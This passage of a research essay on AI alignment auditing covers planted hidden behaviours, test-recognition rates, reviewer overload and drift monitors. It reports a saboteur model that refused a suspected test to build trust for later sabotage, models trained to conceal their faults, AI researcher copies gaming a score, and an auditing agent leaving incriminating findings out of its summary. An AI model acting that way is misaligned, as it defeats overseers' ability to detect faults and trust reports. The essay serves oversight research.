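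Counting only missed faults would also make a bad audit look good. An auditor who flags every model never misses a fault, but the developer then wastes time investigating harmless models or learns to ignore the warnings.

### How much the method matters

Human auditors can't search for the same fault twice, because after the first attempt they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and repeated each investigation 16 times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. In each run the agent wrote 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

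The effort was the same in every run, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of time. But success varied with the agent's tools. An agent that could only talk to the target model succeeded in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58% when a second AI model supplied many varied pieces of text for the target to continue.

Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had then been penalised for confessing during further training. With these models, nine of the twelve extra tools lowered the agent's success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

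A fault that seems nearly impossible to find with one method can be easy to find with another. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation, and none of the tools for examining the models' internal activity helped. When another tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with one version of the model and 14 of 16 with another.

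More evidence can also make an audit worse. One tool gave the agent summaries of earlier test conversations, and agents that read them asked the target only about a third as many questions. They found some behaviours more often but missed others they would normally have found, and the overall success rate fell to 30.9%. Another tool altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest. The target then often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

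### When reviewers have too much to read

Software companies are an early example of what happens when AI produces work faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of code changes each engineer completed, and they roughly did so after ten months. The total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

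| Share of code changes | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Received any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Received a human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Received an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares are measured from the same starting point as the growth in volume, the total number of changes with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, but the number per reviewer rose by only about 11%. Each reviewer therefore seems to have done about as much careful reviewing as before, although there were three times as many changes. The number of changes that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

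Obvious failures did not become more common. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers weren't more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary bugs, and the automated reviewers may be part of the reason. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. Someone has to notice a problem before undoing the change that caused it, and a subtly weakened alignment test might never cause a visible failure.

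Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found similar signs in public code from 224 organisations. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024, but by June 2026 they wrote fewer than half as many comments per thousand lines. For changes with signs of AI use, comments per thousand lines were at 36% of their early-2024 level. This doesn't prove that reviewers paid less attention, because the code might have needed fewer comments. But an OpenAI researcher quoted in the paper says he barely looks at raw code any more.

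The proposed remedy is to test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. Independent auditors would pick a contribution, such as a change to a training recipe, and question the people who made it, who would have to answer without AI help. If nobody could explain an important part, the project would stop until somebody could. Such an audit could show that 100 hours of review had taught people very little. But a team could understand its training recipe perfectly and still not know what the resulting model would do, and the proposal doesn't require anyone to explain a model's internal workings.

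**A model of a tiring reviewer.** *Oversight Has a Capacity* puts numbers on how overload might affect one reviewer. It assumes that a person reviews the first C cases perfectly and that reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. A program decides which of 125 actions by an AI agent the person sees. In the simulation, the share of dangerous actions that get through depends on C as follows:

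| Cases before the reviewer tires (C) | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, referring everything to reviewers lets more danger through than referring about two thirds. Nobody fitted the rate of decline to real reviewers, and a developer could spread the work over several people or days. Still, the simulation illustrates why 100 hours of review in one week might be worth less than 100 hours over a month.

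People can convince themselves of a wrong answer even when they have enough time to check it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers from GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. Afterwards, people were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. In a separate study, reading arguments for both possible answers helped people when the AI was wrong but didn't help overall. An extra hour of checking may therefore be more useful if someone spends it building the case that the model is misaligned.

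### Models that recognise a test

More testing helps only if the model behaves in tests as it does in real use. In the examination of Claude Mythos Preview mentioned earlier, about 29% of transcripts showed signs that the model recognised a test. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports how often a test conversation passes for a real one. The rate was 4.6% for a set of automated coding audits and rose to 32.8% when the auditing agent could use the instructions, tools and code from real deployments.

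Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever a conversation looks like a test, and misbehaves in one in 1,000 of the others. An audit of 2,100 conversations would include about 97 realistic ones at the lower rate and about 690 at the higher rate. The chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once would rise from 9% to 50%. Reaching 50% with the less realistic tests would take seven times as many conversations.

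The models in the experiment do not seem to have been this cautious. Kissane and colleagues looked for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring, and found that making the tests more realistic did not significantly change how often it occurred. Either the models didn't notice the difference or they cheated regardless. A model with a goal to protect might react differently. One of the saboteurs in Anthropic's audit considered whether an unauthorised request was a test, reasoned that refusing would build trust for later sabotage, and refused. The auditor could see this only because the model wrote down its reasoning.

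If chance determines which tests a model recognises, running more tests will eventually reveal its faults. But some situations are very hard to fake, such as the model having real control over its successor's training. An ordinary audit of any length would miss a fault that appears only in such situations.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Developers can run many AI auditors at once, but copies of the same model may miss the same things. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published by Anthropic in July 2025, describes an AI agent that attempted the audit designed by Marks and colleagues. A single agent found the hidden aim 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, so the researchers ran many in parallel and combined their findings, raising the success rate to 42%.

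That is a large improvement, but smaller than repeated runs could give under ideal conditions. If every run had an independent 13% chance of success, and somebody could always recognise the right answer, four runs would succeed 43% of the time and ten would succeed 75% of the time. The combined system presumably fell short because the agents shared blind spots or because it sometimes failed to pick out the correct finding.

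The experiment behind the tiring-reviewer model gives a rough figure for shared errors in 2026. Three AI reviewers with different instructions, one of them cautious and another pragmatic, judged the same 125 actions. Their majority verdict matched the author's label 74% of the time. So at least two of the three reviewers disagreed with the label in the same way on up to about a quarter of the actions. Some of these disagreements may not be mistakes, because the labels are one person's opinion about what counts as risky.

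Neither result measures how often a checker overlooks a fault it shares with the model it is checking, which is what matters most for a chain of supervisors. Researchers could test this directly by planting the same fault in both models and comparing the checker's miss rate with that of a checker without the fault. The difference would show how much protection a developer loses by using a closely related model to audit the new one.

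### Whether AI help can replace human hours

The two-hour audit is the best example so far of AI saving reviewers' time. The auditing agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, which would take a person 175 hours to read at five minutes each. The researcher focused on the ones with the most worrying scores.

But he couldn't rely on the agent's conclusions, because its report and average scores clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged incriminating behaviour by the other two in individual conversations but left these examples out of its overall summary. The harmless models in this test were also more erratic than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs stand out less. Treutlein and colleagues say that the agent would have succeeded alone if the saboteurs had been compared with a released model. Human time was therefore most valuable for reading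 the original evidence, since an overloaded reviewer who read only the summary would have missed two saboteurs.

AI systems can also look for better ways to supervise models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that tried to improve weak-to-strong training. The copies proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results, and a separate server scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered.

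Two human researchers had spent seven days improving existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000, the nine copies had recovered 97%. The result is impressive, but the copies also worked many more hours than the two people, who would have spent only about 112 hours if they worked eight hours a day.

A team that looked only at the best method's 97% result would have been far too optimistic about how well it carried over to other work. The method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics but only 47% on coding, which was still twice the human result. The second-best method worked on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. This was a single early trial with a simple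 scoring method, so it doesn't rule out success at that scale.

Some of the AI researchers also gamed the score. In one set of math problems, the most common answer was usually correct, so one copy ignored the weak supervisor and told the strong model to choose the most common answer. Another copy, which had to judge whether programs were correct, ran them and read off the result. Both tricks raise the score without improving supervision. The human researchers noticed and disqualified these entries. Anthropic concludes that people must inspect the methods as well as the results, using evaluations that the AI systems can't alter.

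The copies also quickly settled on similar ideas when they weren't given different starting suggestions, and they recovered less than 70% of the gap. This is another sign that ten copies of a model aren't equivalent to ten independent researchers.

All of this depended on a score that the researchers could calculate because they had the correct answers. The later experiments on ten known alignment failures had benchmarks too. When nobody has the answers, people must judge whether a method works. AI can then worsen the shortage of reviewers by producing plausible ideas faster than anyone can evaluate them.

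### Monitoring drift in every cycle

Another way to save time is to measure a system's drift automatically and call in people only when it gets too high. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary proposal of this kind. Its Goal Drift Index combines changes in the meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical properties of a model's output. If the index passes a threshold, the process stops.

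They tested it with Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness, with up to 20 rounds of improvement per task. Scores rose by 18.3% in coding and 16.8% in mathematics, while average drift stayed below the threshold of 0.44. Average drift on the truthfulness tasks was also below the threshold, at 0.354, but scores rose by only 3.8% and separate checks recorded 170 violations, 91 of them fabricated claims. Someone relying on the index alone might therefore have had little warning of these violations.

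The results need confirmation. Sahoo and colleagues set the threshold using only 18 tasks with three rounds each. They also report in one place that 27.5% of tasks settled within the limit and in another that 91.5% did. They planted no hidden misalignment, so the experiment didn't measure how often it would be missed.

Even a reliable drift detector would miss a fault that was there from the start, such as the indifference to energy use in Armstrong's example, because it compares a system with its earlier self. It could also raise a false alarm if a useful new skill changed the output a great deal. The method is probably better suited to deciding where to look first than to approving a model.

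### The likely shape of the detection curve

No audit described here measured how the miss rate changes as people spend more time on the same model with the same methods. But the results suggest that each method quickly finds the faults it is suited to and then makes slower progress, and that detection can jump when auditors switch methods.

The experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues show why progress slows. An agent limited to ordinary conversation found excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but in only 17 of 64 did it find a habit of deferring to users even when they were wrong. In one group of models, it found opposition to AI regulation in one of 16. The table shows what would happen if further runs were independent and had the same chances of success.

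| Planted behaviour | Found after 1 run | After 4 runs | After 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive concern for animals | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Deferring to users who are wrong | 27% | 71% | 99% |
| Opposition to AI regulation | 6% | 23% | 64% |
| Average of the three | 42% | 65% | 88% |
| If all three were equally easy to find | 42% | 89% | over 99.9% |

The last row follows the exponential curve from the fixed-budget example. The average of the three behaviours rises much more slowly, because the easy faults are soon found. Shared blind spots would slow it further. Somebody would also have to work out which of the 160 guesses from 16 runs was right. But with a better tool, the agent found the opposition to regulation in 15 of 16 runs. A developer would learn far more from one run with that tool than from several more conversations.

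The evidence shows that faults can escape particular methods for a long time, as Cedar did for 160 hours, but not that any fault would escape every method forever. The 40% figure in the fixed-budget example is still not based on any measurement.

To estimate the curve, researchers would need to give separate teams models with different planted faults, along with some harmless models, and record when each team found its fault. Suppose 20 teams each had up to 400 hours to find one fault. If the exponential formula from the earlier example were right, fewer than one team would fail on average. If no check could find 40% of the faults, about eight would fail. The results could distinguish these two cases, but the experiment would take up to 8,000 hours of skilled work.

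A 400-hour check would not distinguish undetectable faults from those that take very long to detect. If 40% of the faults took 2,000 hours to detect on average, about seven teams would still not find theirs within 400 hours. The difference hardly matters to a developer who has only 400 hours to check a model.

AI auditors could provide a cheaper first estimate. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and agent, so others could repeat the investigations with 100,000 or 400,000 tokens instead of 25,000 and see which faults the agent still missed. Researchers could also plant the same faults in models that exceed the auditor's capability by increasing amounts. This would test whether checks take longer as the capability gap grows, which matters as much as the shape of the curve when choosing between many stages and few.
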